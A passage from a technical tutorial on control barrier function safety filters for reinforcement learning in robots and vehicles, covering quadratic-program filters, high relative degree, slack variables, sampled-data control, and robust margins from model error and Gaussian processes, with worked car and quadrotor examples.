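$$h(t) \ \ge\ h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t} .$$

The right-hand side never reaches zero, so a machine that starts inside the safe set stays there. A car that starts with $h = 4$ m and $\alpha = 0.5$ still has a safety margin of at least 1.47 m after two seconds.

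For a general function $\alpha$, the argument depends only on the edge of the set, where $h = 0$ and therefore $\alpha(h) = 0$, so the condition becomes $\dot h \ge 0$. Nagumo showed in the 1940s that a machine cannot leave the set if $h$ never decreases on its edge. The proof requires that the gradient of $h$ not vanish on the edge and that the executed action be a Lipschitz continuous function of the state, which means that a small change in the state changes the action by at most a fixed multiple of that change. Without Lipschitz continuity, the equations of motion may not have a unique solution.

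The proof uses the restriction only at the edge of the safe set, but a filter that acts only there has to change the action abruptly when the machine reaches it. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, point out that an earlier method of this kind produced discontinuous control and could chatter. Other early methods required $\dot h \ge 0$ throughout the safe set. For the car this means $-v(1 + u/a_{\max}) \ge 0$, so it would have to brake fully whenever it was moving, even 100 m from the wall. The term $-\alpha(h)$ allows $h$ to fall while it is large and tightens the restriction gradually as $h$ shrinks.

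The condition also excludes very little in principle. If a safe set is closed and bounded and some controller can keep the machine inside it, then the $h$ that describes the set satisfies the definition for some function $\alpha$, provided the gradient of $h$ is nonzero on the edge. The theorem establishes only that a suitable $\alpha$ exists, so the particular constant an engineer has picked may not work. Ames and colleagues constructed an example with an unbounded set in which the machine always stays inside, although no $\alpha$ satisfies the condition.

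Outside the safe set $h$ is negative, so the condition requires $h$ to rise, and the filter drives the machine back towards the set. In their 2019 overview, Ames and colleagues consider this valuable in practice because noise and modelling errors may push a machine out. For the car at 0.9 m and 2 m/s, however, $h$ is −0.1, and with $\alpha = 1$ the filter requires braking at 2.1 m/s², which the brakes cannot deliver. The car can recover only if the engineer has kept some braking power in reserve, for instance by defining $h$ with a braking rate of 1.5 m/s² instead of 2.

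### The quadratic program and its closed form

The condition is linear in the action, so the projection onto the safe actions is a quadratic program:

$$u_{\text{exec}} = \arg\min_u \tfrac12 \lVert u - u_{\text{prop}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u \ge -\alpha(h(x)) .$$

With one constraint and no limits on the action, the solution has the same closed form as in the learned safety layer, with $-L_g h$ in the role of the network's output $g(s)$. The filter first calculates by how much the proposed action satisfies or violates the condition:

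$$r = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u_{\text{prop}} + \alpha(h(x)) .$$

If $r \ge 0$, the proposed action passes unchanged. Otherwise the filter executes

$$u_{\text{exec}} = u_{\text{prop}} - \frac{r}{\lVert L_g h(x) \rVert^2}\, L_g h(x)^{\top} .$$

Suppose the car is 2 m from the wall at 2 m/s, $\alpha$ is 1, and the policy outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s². Then $h = 1$, $L_f h = -2$ and $L_g h = -1$, which gives $r = -2 - 1 + 1 = -2$. The executed action is $1 - (-2)/1 \cdot (-1) = -1$, the value in the table.

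This correction takes as little computation as the safety layer's. It accounts for momentum because $h$ includes the stopping distance, but it is only as reliable as the equations of motion and the estimate of braking capacity.

Ames and colleagues originally combined the safety constraint with a second constraint that moved the machine towards a goal, such as a set cruising speed. They made the goal constraint soft, so the program could miss the set speed but could not violate the safety constraint. In reinforcement learning, the policy's proposed action replaces the goal constraint.

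### When the action does not appear in the derivative

The distance to the wall, $h = d$, does not work as a barrier function for the car because its derivative, $\dot h = -v$, does not contain the acceleration. The condition becomes $v \le \alpha d$, and the policy's next action cannot change whether the car currently satisfies it. With $\alpha = 1$, the filter allows a car 2.1 m from the wall at 2 m/s to accelerate at full power. A tenth of a second later, the car is 1.89 m from the wall at 2.2 m/s, and the program has no solution, although full braking would still stop the car in time. The closed form also fails, because $L_g h = 0$ makes its denominator zero.

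The relative degree of $h$ is the number of times it must be differentiated before the action appears. Distance has relative degree one for a robot whose actions are velocities and two for one whose actions are forces. The policy in OptLayer in effect commands velocities, so its collision constraint could use the distance $d$ directly. That constraint is the barrier condition $\dot h \ge -\alpha h$ with $h = d - d_m$.

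Exponential control barrier functions, which the 2019 overview presents, repair the problem by adding a constraint for each differentiation. For the car the method has two steps:

1. Replace $h = d$ by $\psi_1 = \dot h + p_1 h = -v + p_1 d$, with a positive constant $p_1$. Keeping $\psi_1$ non-negative imposes a speed limit of $p_1 d$ that tightens as the car nears the wall.
2. Require $\dot\psi_1 + p_2 \psi_1 \ge 0$, with another positive constant $p_2$. This condition contains the acceleration and works out to $u \le p_1 p_2\, d - (p_1 + p_2)\, v$.

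With both constants equal to 1, the acceleration limit at 5 m and 2 m/s is $5 - 4 = 1$ m/s². At the same speed, the car may coast but not accelerate at 4 m, and it must brake fully at 2 m. The construction uses pole placement, a standard tool of control engineering. The constants set the poles of a linear system, $-p_1$ and $-p_2$, which must be real and negative. The car must also respect the speed limit from the start, so if it begins at 5 m and 2 m/s, $p_1$ must be at least 0.4.

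Ames and colleagues apply the method to DURUS, a simulated two-legged robot that walks across stepping stones and would fall if it missed one by a few centimetres. The foot's position matters only when it lands, so they turn this requirement into constraints that hold throughout the step: the moving foot must stay inside one circle and outside another, and the region between the circles leads to the stone. Both constraints are on the foot's position, but the motors produce torques, so the relative degree is two.

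Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, generalise the method by replacing the constants $p_i$ with increasing functions, which gives a high-order control barrier function. This function keeps the state in the set where $h$ and all the intermediate functions are non-negative, which is usually smaller than the set where $h \ge 0$.

Xiao and Belta also note that these constraints can conflict with the limits of the actuators. For example, when the car is 5 m from the wall and moving at 5 m/s, it is exactly at the speed limit for $p_1 = 1$, and the filter requires it to brake at 5 m/s². If its brakes can deliver at most 2 m/s², it needs 6.25 m to stop, so it will hit the wall even though every function in the construction is still non-negative. To rule this out for a car with a top speed of 10 m/s, the engineer has to lower $p_1$ to 0.2. At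 2 m/s the car must then stay at least 10 m from the wall, whereas the stopping-distance function requires only 1 m. Xiao and Belta propose scaling the functions down in a similar way to make the constraints compatible with the actuators.

The recipe can also fail because the action has no effect in certain states. For example, suppose a vehicle drives at constant speed and can only steer. When it heads straight for the centre of a round obstacle, steering slightly left or right does not change the second derivative of the distance. The relative degree is two except when the vehicle is on this course, which is when the filter is needed most. *High-order Barrier Functions* (2021) weakens the requirement so that the action need not appear in every state, provided that the final inequality still has a solution. Some systems still cannot be handled. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions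 for higher-order systems* (2026) gives an example in which the usual relative-degree condition fails for every barrier function.

### Limited actuators and conflicting constraints

The stopping-distance function avoids these difficulties for the car because it accounts for the strength of the brakes, but many barrier functions include no such limit. For adaptive cruise control, Ames and colleagues began with the rule that a car should stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, which gives $h = D - 1.8\,v$, where $D$ is the gap between the vehicles. The acceleration appears in the first derivative, so the relative degree is one and the program has a solution as long as the wheel force is unlimited. But a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s would need to brake at 11 m/s² on reaching the 1.8-second limit, which is more than the acceleration of gravity. In simulation, the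 filter kept the required gap but exceeded the usual comfort limits on acceleration and braking.

Ames and colleagues then derived two barrier functions for a car with bounded wheel force: a simple one that gives up some safe states, and a more complicated one that yields the maximal safe set when rolling resistance is ignored. For lane keeping, they used a function of the same form as the car's $h$, but replaced the distance to the wall with the sideways distance to the edge of the permitted region. They obtained each function by reasoning about one particular vehicle. They called the general problem with bounded inputs an open question for constraints of high relative degree.

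*A Comprehensive Review on Control Barrier Functions* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons a program may have no solution: actuators that are too weak, barrier functions that describe the geometry of the danger but not the dynamics, and badly chosen parameters. The review associates a small $\alpha$ with weak enforcement of safety, but inside the safe set a small $\alpha$ restricts the car more. A large $\alpha$ can still make the program unsolvable when $h$ does not account for the actuators' limits, because the filter starts correcting too late for the machine to carry out the correction.

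Barrier functions that are each sound alone can also conflict. Suppose that a wall ahead requires the car to brake at 1 m/s² or more, but a truck close behind makes braking above 0.5 m/s² unsafe. No acceleration then satisfies both constraints. To rule out such conflicts, one has to find a set of states in each of which some action within the actuators' limits satisfies all the constraints.

One way to obtain such a set is to start from a fallback policy. The car's $h$ is the smallest distance to the wall that the car would reach under full braking. Similarly, for any fixed evasive manoeuvre, $h$ can be the smallest safety margin along the resulting path. Under mild conditions this is a valid barrier function, and the first action of the manoeuvre always satisfies its constraint. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) builds its filter on this principle,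 with a learned fallback policy that steers the system to a small region known to be safe. The filter's program then always has a solution within the actuator limits, and its constraints have relative degree one whatever the dynamics. It is harder to find a fallback policy that works from many states, which matters because the safe set contains only the states from which the policy can keep the system safe.

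### Slack variables

When the program has no solution, the common remedy is to soften the barrier condition, much as Sheebaelhamd and colleagues softened the limits of their safety layer. With a squared penalty instead of their linear one, the program becomes

$$\min_{u,\ \delta \ge 0}\ \tfrac12\lVert u - u_{\text{prop}}\rVert^2 + p\,\delta^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u \ge -\alpha(h(x)) - \delta .$$

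The slack variable $\delta$ measures the violation of the barrier constraint, and the weight $p$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes it. The program now has a solution even with strict limits on the action, but the invariance argument no longer applies. At the edge of the safe set the condition is now $\dot h \ge -\delta$, so $h$ may become negative.

A squared penalty weakens the filter even when the strict program has a solution. When the car is 1 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, only full braking avoids a collision. If the policy proposes an acceleration of 1 m/s², the optimum always includes some violation, because the squared penalty is tiny for small violations. With $p = 10$ the optimum is $\delta = 3/21 \approx 0.14$, and the car brakes at 1.86 m/s² instead of 2. If it holds this value for one control step of 0.1 s, it will hit the wall at about 0.2 m/s even if it brakes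 fully from then on. Raising $p$ to 1,000 reduces the shortfall in braking to 0.0015 m/s². A linear penalty with a large enough weight avoids this error, because even a small violation adds more to the objective than the smaller correction removes.

When the strict program has no solution, no penalty can restore the guarantee. The filter then uses the slack to select an action that violates the condition only slightly, which may or may not prevent damage. A filter that puts slack on the safety constraint, and not only on the goal, gives up the property that Ames and colleagues designed the program to provide. It should at least record every step at which $\delta$ is above zero, since the proof does not cover those steps.

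### Control in discrete time steps

So far we have assumed that the filter updates the action continuously. But a digital controller measures the state, computes an action and holds it until the next measurement, a scheme called zero-order hold. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) states that satisfying the barrier condition only when the state is measured does not guarantee safety.

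The car can fail in this way if $\alpha$ is too large for the control step. With $\alpha = 20$ per second, a car 1.1 m from the wall at 2 m/s has $h = 0.1$, and the filter lets it coast. After a step of 0.1 s, the car is 0.9 m from the wall, still moving at 2 m/s, and can no longer avoid a collision. In continuous time, the filter would have required braking almost at once.

A smaller $\alpha$ does not remove the problem entirely. When the car stands still with its bumper against the wall, $v = 0$ makes both $L_f h$ and $L_g h$ zero, so the condition holds for every acceleration. The filter would permit full acceleration for one step, which would push the car 1 cm into the wall. Here the permitted acceleration also jumps from 2 to −2 m/s² as soon as the car begins to move, which violates the assumption of Lipschitz continuity.

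The direct remedy is to impose the condition on the state at the end of the step. The discrete-time condition is

$$h(x_{k+1}) - h(x_k) \ \ge\ -\gamma\, h(x_k), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1 ,$$

where $x_{k+1}$ is the state that the action would produce. It implies $h(x_k) \ge (1-\gamma)^k h(x_0)$, so $h$ cannot become negative at any measurement. In one step, the car's $h$ falls by exactly $s\,(1 + u/a_{\max})$, where $s$ is the distance it covers. At 1.1 m and 2 m/s, the condition with $\gamma = 1$ therefore limits the acceleration to −0.98 m/s², the value that a direct calculation of the safe actions gave earlier. It also keeps a car at the wall from accelerating.

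With $\gamma = 1$, the discrete-time condition requires only that the next state be in the safe set. The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues imposes this condition with $h = C - c$ and a learned prediction of the next signal. The layer can still fail when the system has momentum, because the states with $c \le C$ need not form a control-invariant set.

The drawback of the exact condition is that $h(x_{k+1})$ is usually nonlinear in the action, even if the action enters the equations of motion linearly. For the car, the distance $s$ depends on $u$, so the constraint is quadratic. In general, the filter has to either solve a nonlinear program, which takes longer than a quadratic program and may have several local solutions, or approximate the constraint by a linear one.

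The condition also doesn't account for what happens between measurements. A drone flying at 10 m/s covers 1 m in a step of 0.1 s and could hit a thin pole between two measured positions that are both safe. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) adds a margin $\delta$ to the right-hand side of the condition, large enough to cover the furthest $h$ can dip within a step, so that the guarantee holds at all times.

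Other methods keep the linear constraint of the continuous-time filter and tighten it. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* subtracts a bound on how far apart $\dot h$ and $\alpha(h)$ can move while the controller holds the action. A larger bound forces stronger corrections, so the paper aims to make the bound as small as possible. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) instead allows small violations. It proves that the machine stays within a slightly enlarged set if the error from holding the action is small enough, and fast sampling keeps that error small. The enlarged set is safe only if the engineer left a margin between the original set and the states that are actually dangerous.

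The treatment of time steps matters for a learning agent because exploration noise makes the proposed action jump at each step. The original theorem assumes that the executed action is a continuous function of the state, and these jumps violate that assumption. Yun and colleagues therefore state their guarantees for the sampled system and extend them to the time between samples by assuming that the controller runs fast enough.

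### Computation time

A small quadratic program can be solved quickly enough for robot control. By 2016, engineers had run controllers of this type on a human-sized walking robot and on scale-model cars at 200 to 1,000 updates per second. Aircraft and large-scale simulations remain difficult applications. Before an aircraft may use a solver for flight control, someone has to certify that the solver will return an answer in time in every flight condition. Reinforcement learning often simulates thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors, and each robot would need its own program solved at every step.

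Formulas had long existed for one or two constraints. In December 2025, Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, gave one for any number. It rests on the fact that only the active constraints, those whose boundaries the solution touches, affect the answer. Write each constraint as $b_i^{\top} u + a_i \le 0$, with $b_i = -L_g h_i^{\top}$ and $a_i = -L_f h_i - \alpha(h_i)$. For a guess $I$ of the active constraints, collect the vectors $b_i$ as the columns of a matrix $B$ and the numbers $a_i$ in a vector $a$. The candidate solution is

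$$\lambda = (B^{\top}B)^{-1}\,(B^{\top}u_{\text{prop}} + a), \qquad u = u_{\text{prop}} - B\lambda .$$

The guess is correct if the columns of $B$ are linearly independent, no entry of $\lambda$ is negative, and $u$ satisfies all the remaining constraints strictly.

The closed form of the 2018 safety layer gives the wrong action at the corner where each component has a limit of 0.2 and the proposal is $(1, 0.8)$. A guess that contains only the first constraint gives the same wrong action, $(0.2, 0.8)$, and fails the test because the second component exceeds its limit. A guess that contains both constraints gives multipliers of 0.8 and 0.6 and the correct action, $(0.2, 0.2)$.

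Trying every possible guess about which constraints are active takes much more computation as the number of constraints grows, because the number of combinations rises rapidly. In a test on random optimization programs, exhaustive search was faster than a standard solver when there were many action dimensions and few constraints, but slower when there were few action dimensions and many constraints. Mestres and colleagues therefore reuse the guess from the previous control step. A machine moves only a short way in one step, so the same constraints usually remain active, and checking one guess takes little computation. The filter calls a solver or begins a search only if the check fails.

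In a simulation of three quadrotors flying among 16 obstacles, with 54 safety constraints and 18 limits on the actions, the filter called the solver at 112 of 2,000 time steps. On average, it ran 6.74 times faster than a filter that called the solver at every step. In a simulated aircraft with limits on its roll and yaw rates, the filter searched for the active constraints 8 times in 3,000 steps.

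Mestres and colleagues also trained a reinforcement learning agent in 4,096 parallel environments to reach a target without touching walls or round obstacles. Each training iteration took less time with their method than with a solver, and the difference grew with the number of obstacles. An earlier system for training with barrier functions had used only one constraint at a time because solvers were too slow. Mestres and colleagues' agent sets its velocity directly, so their experiment measures computation speed on the simplest dynamics, without momentum.

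The formula returns the same action as an exact solver, so it has the same limitations. It applies only where the program has a solution, and in the aircraft simulation Mestres and colleagues had to add slack variables to guarantee one. They also acknowledge that the system may violate the constraints between control steps unless the engineer tightens them for sampled control.

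## Dynamics models, their errors and the margins that cover them

The safety proof for a control barrier function filter applies to the machine that the equations of motion describe. If the real machine responds differently, the filter can satisfy its condition at every step and still allow a collision. Suppose the car's brake pads are worn, and it decelerates at only 1.6 m/s² when the filter commands 2 m/s². From 2 m/s, it now needs $2^2/(2 \cdot 1.6) = 1.25$ m to stop, but the filter still uses 1 m in its calculation.

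With $\alpha = 10$, the filter lets the car coast until it is 1.2 m from the wall. Even with full braking from there, the car hits the wall at 0.4 m/s. With a much larger $\alpha$, the car can come within 1 m at almost 2 m/s, and the impact speed rises to about 0.9 m/s. A small $\alpha$ can hide the error because the filter starts braking early enough for the weak brakes to stop the car, but the proof no longer guarantees this. On the edge of the assumed safe set, where $h$ must not fall, even full braking gives $\dot h = -v + 0.8v = -0.2v$, so $h$ continues to fall.

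### The robust barrier condition

Let $w(x)$ be the model error, which is the difference between the real rate of change of the state and the predicted one:

$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)\,u + w(x) .$$

By the chain rule, the error adds $\nabla h \cdot w$ to $\dot h$. Nobody knows $w$ exactly, but suppose it always lies in a known set $W(x)$. The most it can then subtract from $\dot h$ is

$$\rho(x) = -\min_{w \in W(x)} \nabla h(x) \cdot w .$$

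The robust barrier condition deducts this amount from the predicted rate of change:

$$L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u - \rho(x) \ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x)) .$$

The real $\dot h$ is at least as large as the left-hand side, so the real machine satisfies the original condition and the invariance proof applies again. Since $\rho$ does not depend on the action, the constraint stays linear in $u$ and the filter still solves a quadratic program.

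Finding the minimum takes little computation if $W(x)$ is the convex hull of a few points, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them. Since $\nabla h \cdot w$ is linear in $w$, its minimum lies at a corner. Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021) therefore check only the corners in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*. If $W(x)$ is a box with centre $\mu$ and half-widths $k\sigma$, the minimum has a formula, which gives $\rho = -\nabla h^{\top}\mu + k\,|\nabla h|^{\top}\sigma$, where $|\nabla h|$ is the absolute value of each entry.

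For the car, the error is a loss of up to 0.4 m/s² of braking. Adding a margin to the old barrier function, with its stopping distance of $v^2/4$, does not work. On the edge of the safe set, the filter would require a braking command of 2.4 m/s², which is above the maximum. The stopping distance in $h$ has to change too. With $h = d - v^2/3.2$, where $d$ is again the distance to the wall, the margin is $\rho = 0.25\,v$ and the condition becomes

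$$u \ \le\ 1.6\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right) - 0.4 .$$

On the edge of the new safe set, this requires a command of exactly −2 m/s², and the worn brakes then deliver a deceleration of 1.6 m/s². At 2 m from the wall and 2 m/s, with $\alpha = 1$, the limit falls from −1 to −1.4 m/s². A margin therefore restricts the agent's actions somewhat inside the safe set and also makes the set smaller.

### Fixed worst-case bounds

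The simplest way to choose $W$ is to bound the error by the largest value that seems possible. The guarantee then holds with certainty as long as the real error never exceeds that bound. For example, an engineer who knew only that the brakes deliver at least half their nominal strength would have to keep the car at least 2 m from the wall at 2 m/s.

In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) tested a fixed bound on model error using a real quadrotor. Their model treats the vehicle as a point mass that moves vertically between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m, with an unknown extra acceleration of up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction. They used reachability analysis to compute the safe set for the worst case within this bound. The learning algorithm set the motor thrust until the vehicle reached the edge of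 the safe set, where a fallback policy took over.

The learned policy started with all its weights at zero, so the quadrotor went into free fall. At the edge of the safe set, the fallback policy applied full thrust and stopped the vehicle just above the floor. The fallback policy intervened repeatedly for the next half minute. After about 40 seconds the learned policy could make the vehicle climb, and after 60 seconds it roughly followed a path that alternated between heights of 1.5 m and 0.1 m. The vehicle never crashed, although the point-mass model leaves out most of the physics of a quadrotor.

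Fisac and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing the bound on model error. A wide bound shrinks the safe set and restricts learning, but a narrow one may not contain the real error, in which case the guarantee no longer applies. A fixed bound must also be wide enough everywhere to cover the error in the worst state, even if the model is accurate in most states.

### Disturbance observers

A disturbance observer is a small program that estimates the error while the machine runs. It compares the measured acceleration with the model's prediction and smooths the difference. The filter adds the estimate $\hat w$ to the model and needs a margin only for the remaining gap. In its simplest form, the estimate follows $\dot{\hat w} = L\,(w - \hat w)$, where $L$ sets how fast it adapts. If the true error changes by at most $b$ per second, then

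$$|w(t) - \hat w(t)| \ \le\ |w(0) - \hat w(0)|\,e^{-Lt} + \frac{b}{L} .$$

For example, with $L = 10$ per second and $b = 0.5$ m/s³, an initial gap of 0.4 m/s² shrinks to about 0.05 m/s² within half a second. The guarantee holds with certainty if the engineer knows $b$ and a bound on the initial gap, and the measurements are accurate. The observer needs no training data. *CBF-RL* (2025), a paper on training policies with barrier filters, cites a version of the observer designed for reinforcement learning.

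An observer estimates only the present error. Worn brakes make no difference while the car coasts, so the estimate stays at zero. When the filter commands full braking, the error jumps to 0.4 m/s², which violates the assumption about $b$. The car may already be too close to the wall by the time the estimate reflects the new error.

### Gaussian process models

A Gaussian process is a regression method that predicts an unknown function and gives a standard deviation for each prediction. It can remember where the model was wrong, so the margin can vary with the state. The engineer first chooses a kernel $k(s,s')$, which specifies how strongly the errors at two states are correlated. Given a vector $y$ of measured errors, the prediction and its variance at a state $s$ are

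$$\mu(s) = k_s^{\top}(K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma^2(s) = k(s,s) - k_s^{\top}(K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_s .$$

The matrix $K$ holds the kernel values between measured states, $k_s$ holds those between $s$ and the measured states, and $\sigma_n$ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise.

Suppose the prior standard deviation of the car's braking error is 0.5 m/s² and that of the measurement noise is 0.1 m/s². After one measurement of 0.4 m/s² at a certain speed, the predicted error at that speed is 0.38 m/s² with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so an interval of two standard deviations either side runs from 0.19 to 0.58. At speeds where the error is almost uncorrelated with the measurement, the interval still runs from −1 to 1.

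The guarantee is now probabilistic. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024) places methods with probabilistic guarantees between hard constraints, which the filter always enforces, and soft constraints, which only encourage safe behaviour. The stated probability depends on the kernel. A kernel chosen for errors that vary smoothly will give intervals that are too narrow if the real error jumps when a foot touches the ground.

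A 95% interval contains the true error with a probability of 95% at any single state, but a run passes through many states, so the chance of a safe run is not necessarily 95%. If the errors at 20 states were independent, all 20 intervals would contain the true error with a probability of only $0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$. Correlation between errors at neighbouring states raises this figure, and an error outside its interval does not always cause a failure.

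### The method of Cheng and colleagues

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, combined a Gaussian process, a barrier filter and an ordinary learning algorithm. They start from a nominal model, which may be poor, for instance because it ignores friction. The real system follows

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t) + g(s_t)\,a_t + w(s_t) ,$$

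where $f$ and $g$ form the nominal model and $w$ is the residual, the part the model leaves out. After each step, subtracting the nominal prediction from the measured state gives one noisy sample of $w$. The Gaussian process learns from these samples between episodes. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of samples, so Cheng and colleagues use only the latest batch of about 1,000.

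Their barrier functions have the form $h(s) = p^{\top}s + q$, so each one bounds the safe set with a flat surface. The filter requires

$$p^{\top}\big(f(s) + g(s)\,a + \mu(s)\big) + q - k_\delta\,|p|^{\top}\sigma(s) \ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\,h(s) - \epsilon .$$

Without $\epsilon$, this is the discrete-time barrier condition applied to the Gaussian process's lower confidence bound on $h$ at the next step. The factor $k_\delta$ sets the confidence level, and $k_\delta = 2$ gives about 95%. The slack $\epsilon$ has a very large weight in the objective, for example $10^{12}$. If the slack never exceeds $\epsilon_{\max}$, the system stays in the larger set where $h \ge -\epsilon_{\max}/\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a slack of 0.01 at each step can add up to a violation of 0.1.

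Cheng and colleagues state that the system stays in the safe set with probability $1-\delta$, the confidence level of their interval. But the interval holds at only one state at a time, so it does not by itself support a claim about a whole run.

The method also changes how the agent learns. With an ordinary filter, the algorithm improves a policy that may still propose driving into an obstacle, while the filter steers the car around it. Cheng and colleagues want each update to start from what the car actually did. At iteration $k$ they therefore add all earlier corrections to the new policy's output:

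$$u_k(s) = u_{\theta_k}(s) + \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} u_j^{\text{CBF}}(s) + u_k^{\text{CBF}}(s) .$$

The first term is the output of the learned policy, the sum contains the corrections from earlier iterations, and the last term is the new correction. Computing the sum exactly would require storing every earlier policy and solving a program for each, so a second neural network learns to approximate it. Errors in this network do not affect safety, because the filter checks the total before the machine executes it. However, with these errors, a theoretical limit on how much performance can drop from one iteration to the next no longer holds.

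The first experiment used a simulated inverted pendulum that had to stay within 1 radian of upright. The nominal model overestimated both the pendulum's mass and its length by 40%. Cheng and colleagues ran DDPG and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. With the filter, the pendulum never left the safe region under either algorithm, and both came close to the best performance quickly. Without the filter, both violated the limit severely while learning. Under the first filtered policy, the filter held the pendulum at the edge of the safe region. By the end of training, the filter no longer intervened.

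This pendulum does not quite satisfy the theory's assumptions, because the model error grows with the torque, while $w(s)$ depends only on the state. The angular acceleration per unit of torque, $3/(ml^2)$, is 3 for the real pendulum but about 1.09 in the nominal model. The absence of violations is good experimental evidence, but it does not follow from the theorem.

In the second experiment, the agent controlled the fourth of five cars in congested traffic and had to save fuel. Its model ignored drag and described the neighbouring drivers inaccurately, and random noise disturbed every car's acceleration. The filter enforced a minimum gap of 2 m, and the reward encouraged one of 3 m. The filtered agents never violated the 2 m limit, even with DDPG, which never found a good policy with or without the filter. Without the filter, TRPO and DDPG had collisions in almost all trials, even late in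 training. Filtered TRPO also learned faster than TRPO alone.

Both experiments assume that someone supplies a valid safe set at the start, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge is difficult to compute.

### Curved obstacles and model-based training

The method of Cheng and colleagues needs flat barriers to keep its discrete-time constraint linear in the action. Emam and colleagues object that such barriers can describe only obstacles with flat sides. They instead use the continuous-time robust condition, which is linear in the action for curved barriers too. For a round obstacle, their barrier is the squared distance to its centre minus the square of the smallest permitted distance. Because the condition is in continuous time, the guarantee depends on solving the program often enough. They also drop the second neural network, which approximates the earlier corrections, because a poor approximation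 could mislead the agent.

The error set is a box built from one Gaussian process for each state dimension, with a half-width of two standard deviations in each. The quoted confidence of 95.5% applies to each dimension separately, so with three independent dimensions, the box would contain the error with a probability of only 87%. Fisac and colleagues avoid this by widening each interval until the whole box reaches the chosen confidence.

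Emam and colleagues tested the filter in two simulations, with ten random seeds for each method. In one, a wheeled robot had to reach a goal among round obstacles on what was effectively a slope, which changed its forward speed by up to 0.1. In the other, the agent drove the fourth of five cars and had to stay at least 3.5 m from its neighbours, which responded to their controls 10% more strongly than the agent's model predicted. They report no violations in either task. As in the earlier study, the model errors were fairly mild and smooth.

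The learned model can also speed up training. Emam and colleagues used it to generate artificial experience for the replay buffer, and with this addition the wheeled robot needed the fewest episodes. They kept the simulated runs short because model errors accumulate from step to step. Cohen and Belta also combined barrier functions with model-based learning in *Safe exploration in model-based reinforcement learning using control barrier functions*. If the filter and the policy's training both rely on one model, an error in it can weaken the filter and bias the training at the same time.

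### How safe data enlarge the permitted region

A learning agent measures the model's error at every step, so its margin need not stay as wide as it was at the start. The loop has four steps:

1. The engineer chooses a wide initial bound and computes a safe set from it.
2. The agent explores inside this set, and the computer records the difference between predicted and measured motion.
3. A regression method turns these differences into a new bound.
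4. The computer recalculates the safe set, which grows if the errors were smaller than assumed, and exploration resumes.

The car is initially assumed to brake at 1.6 m/s², so at 2 m/s it must stay at least 1.25 m from the wall. If data show that the car always brakes at 1.9 m/s² or more, the assumed stopping distance falls to $4/3.8 = 1.05$ m, and the agent gains 20 cm of space. The agent can collect this data safely by braking hard far from the wall, where a longer stopping distance does no harm.

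This works only if the brakes perform the same way near the wall as they did where the data was collected. A wet patch near the wall would make that data misleading. A Gaussian process with a suitable kernel keeps a wide margin in regions far from the agent's data.

The loop can also fail, as the second flight of Fisac and colleagues showed. The quadrotor started with the fixed bound of 1.5 m/s². After 10 seconds, a Gaussian process produced a new 95% bound, and about two seconds later the computer had a new safe set. This set was based on too little data and included unsafe states. A later set, computed from 20 seconds of data, was between the first two in size.

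In the meantime, a monitor that checked the bound kept the quadrotor from crashing. At each step, it used the newest measurements to update the probability that the error at the current state lay inside the bound. When this probability fell below a threshold, the fallback policy took over, even if the vehicle was well inside the computed safe set. The policy intervened several times and kept the vehicle away from the floor until the better set was ready. After that, it made no more interventions of this kind.

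In the third flight, a fan on the floor began to blow at a lighter quadrotor after about 45 seconds, a change that no earlier data could have revealed. The fan's effect grew as the vehicle descended. The assumed bound was 2 m/s². The vehicle struck the ground repeatedly without the monitor, but when the monitor was on, the fallback policy intervened as soon as the measurements did not match the model, and the vehicle stayed out of the airflow for the rest of the flight.

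The monitor's formal guarantee covers only the current state, so Fisac and colleagues call it a useful heuristic for keeping the vehicle out of dangerous regions. A stronger guarantee is possible in principle and would require the bound to hold only on one closed surface inside the safe set, since the vehicle cannot leave without crossing that surface. Checking this requires the joint probability of errors at many points, and the available methods could handle only about 25. Reachability analysis and Gaussian processes also become computationally demanding as the number of state variables grows, and this quadrotor model had only two. Work on this approach continues, for example in *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026).

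### Learned linear models

The methods so far correct a model that an engineer supplies. In May 2026, Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, learned the whole model from data. Koopman theory describes a nonlinear system through many functions of its state, chosen so that their values change approximately linearly over time. Kushwaha and Biron combine the original state variables with 32 bump-shaped functions centred on typical states. The resulting vector $z$ follows

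$$z_{t+1} \approx A z_t + B u_t ,$$

and least squares finds $A$ and $B$ from 10,000 random steps. If $h$ is a linear function of $z$ plus a constant, its predicted next value is linear in the action. The discrete-time condition then gives an ordinary quadratic program, even though the real system is nonlinear. Unlike the model of Dalal and colleagues, this one includes drift. On the other hand, $B$ is constant, so in the model a motor has the same effect in every posture of the robot.

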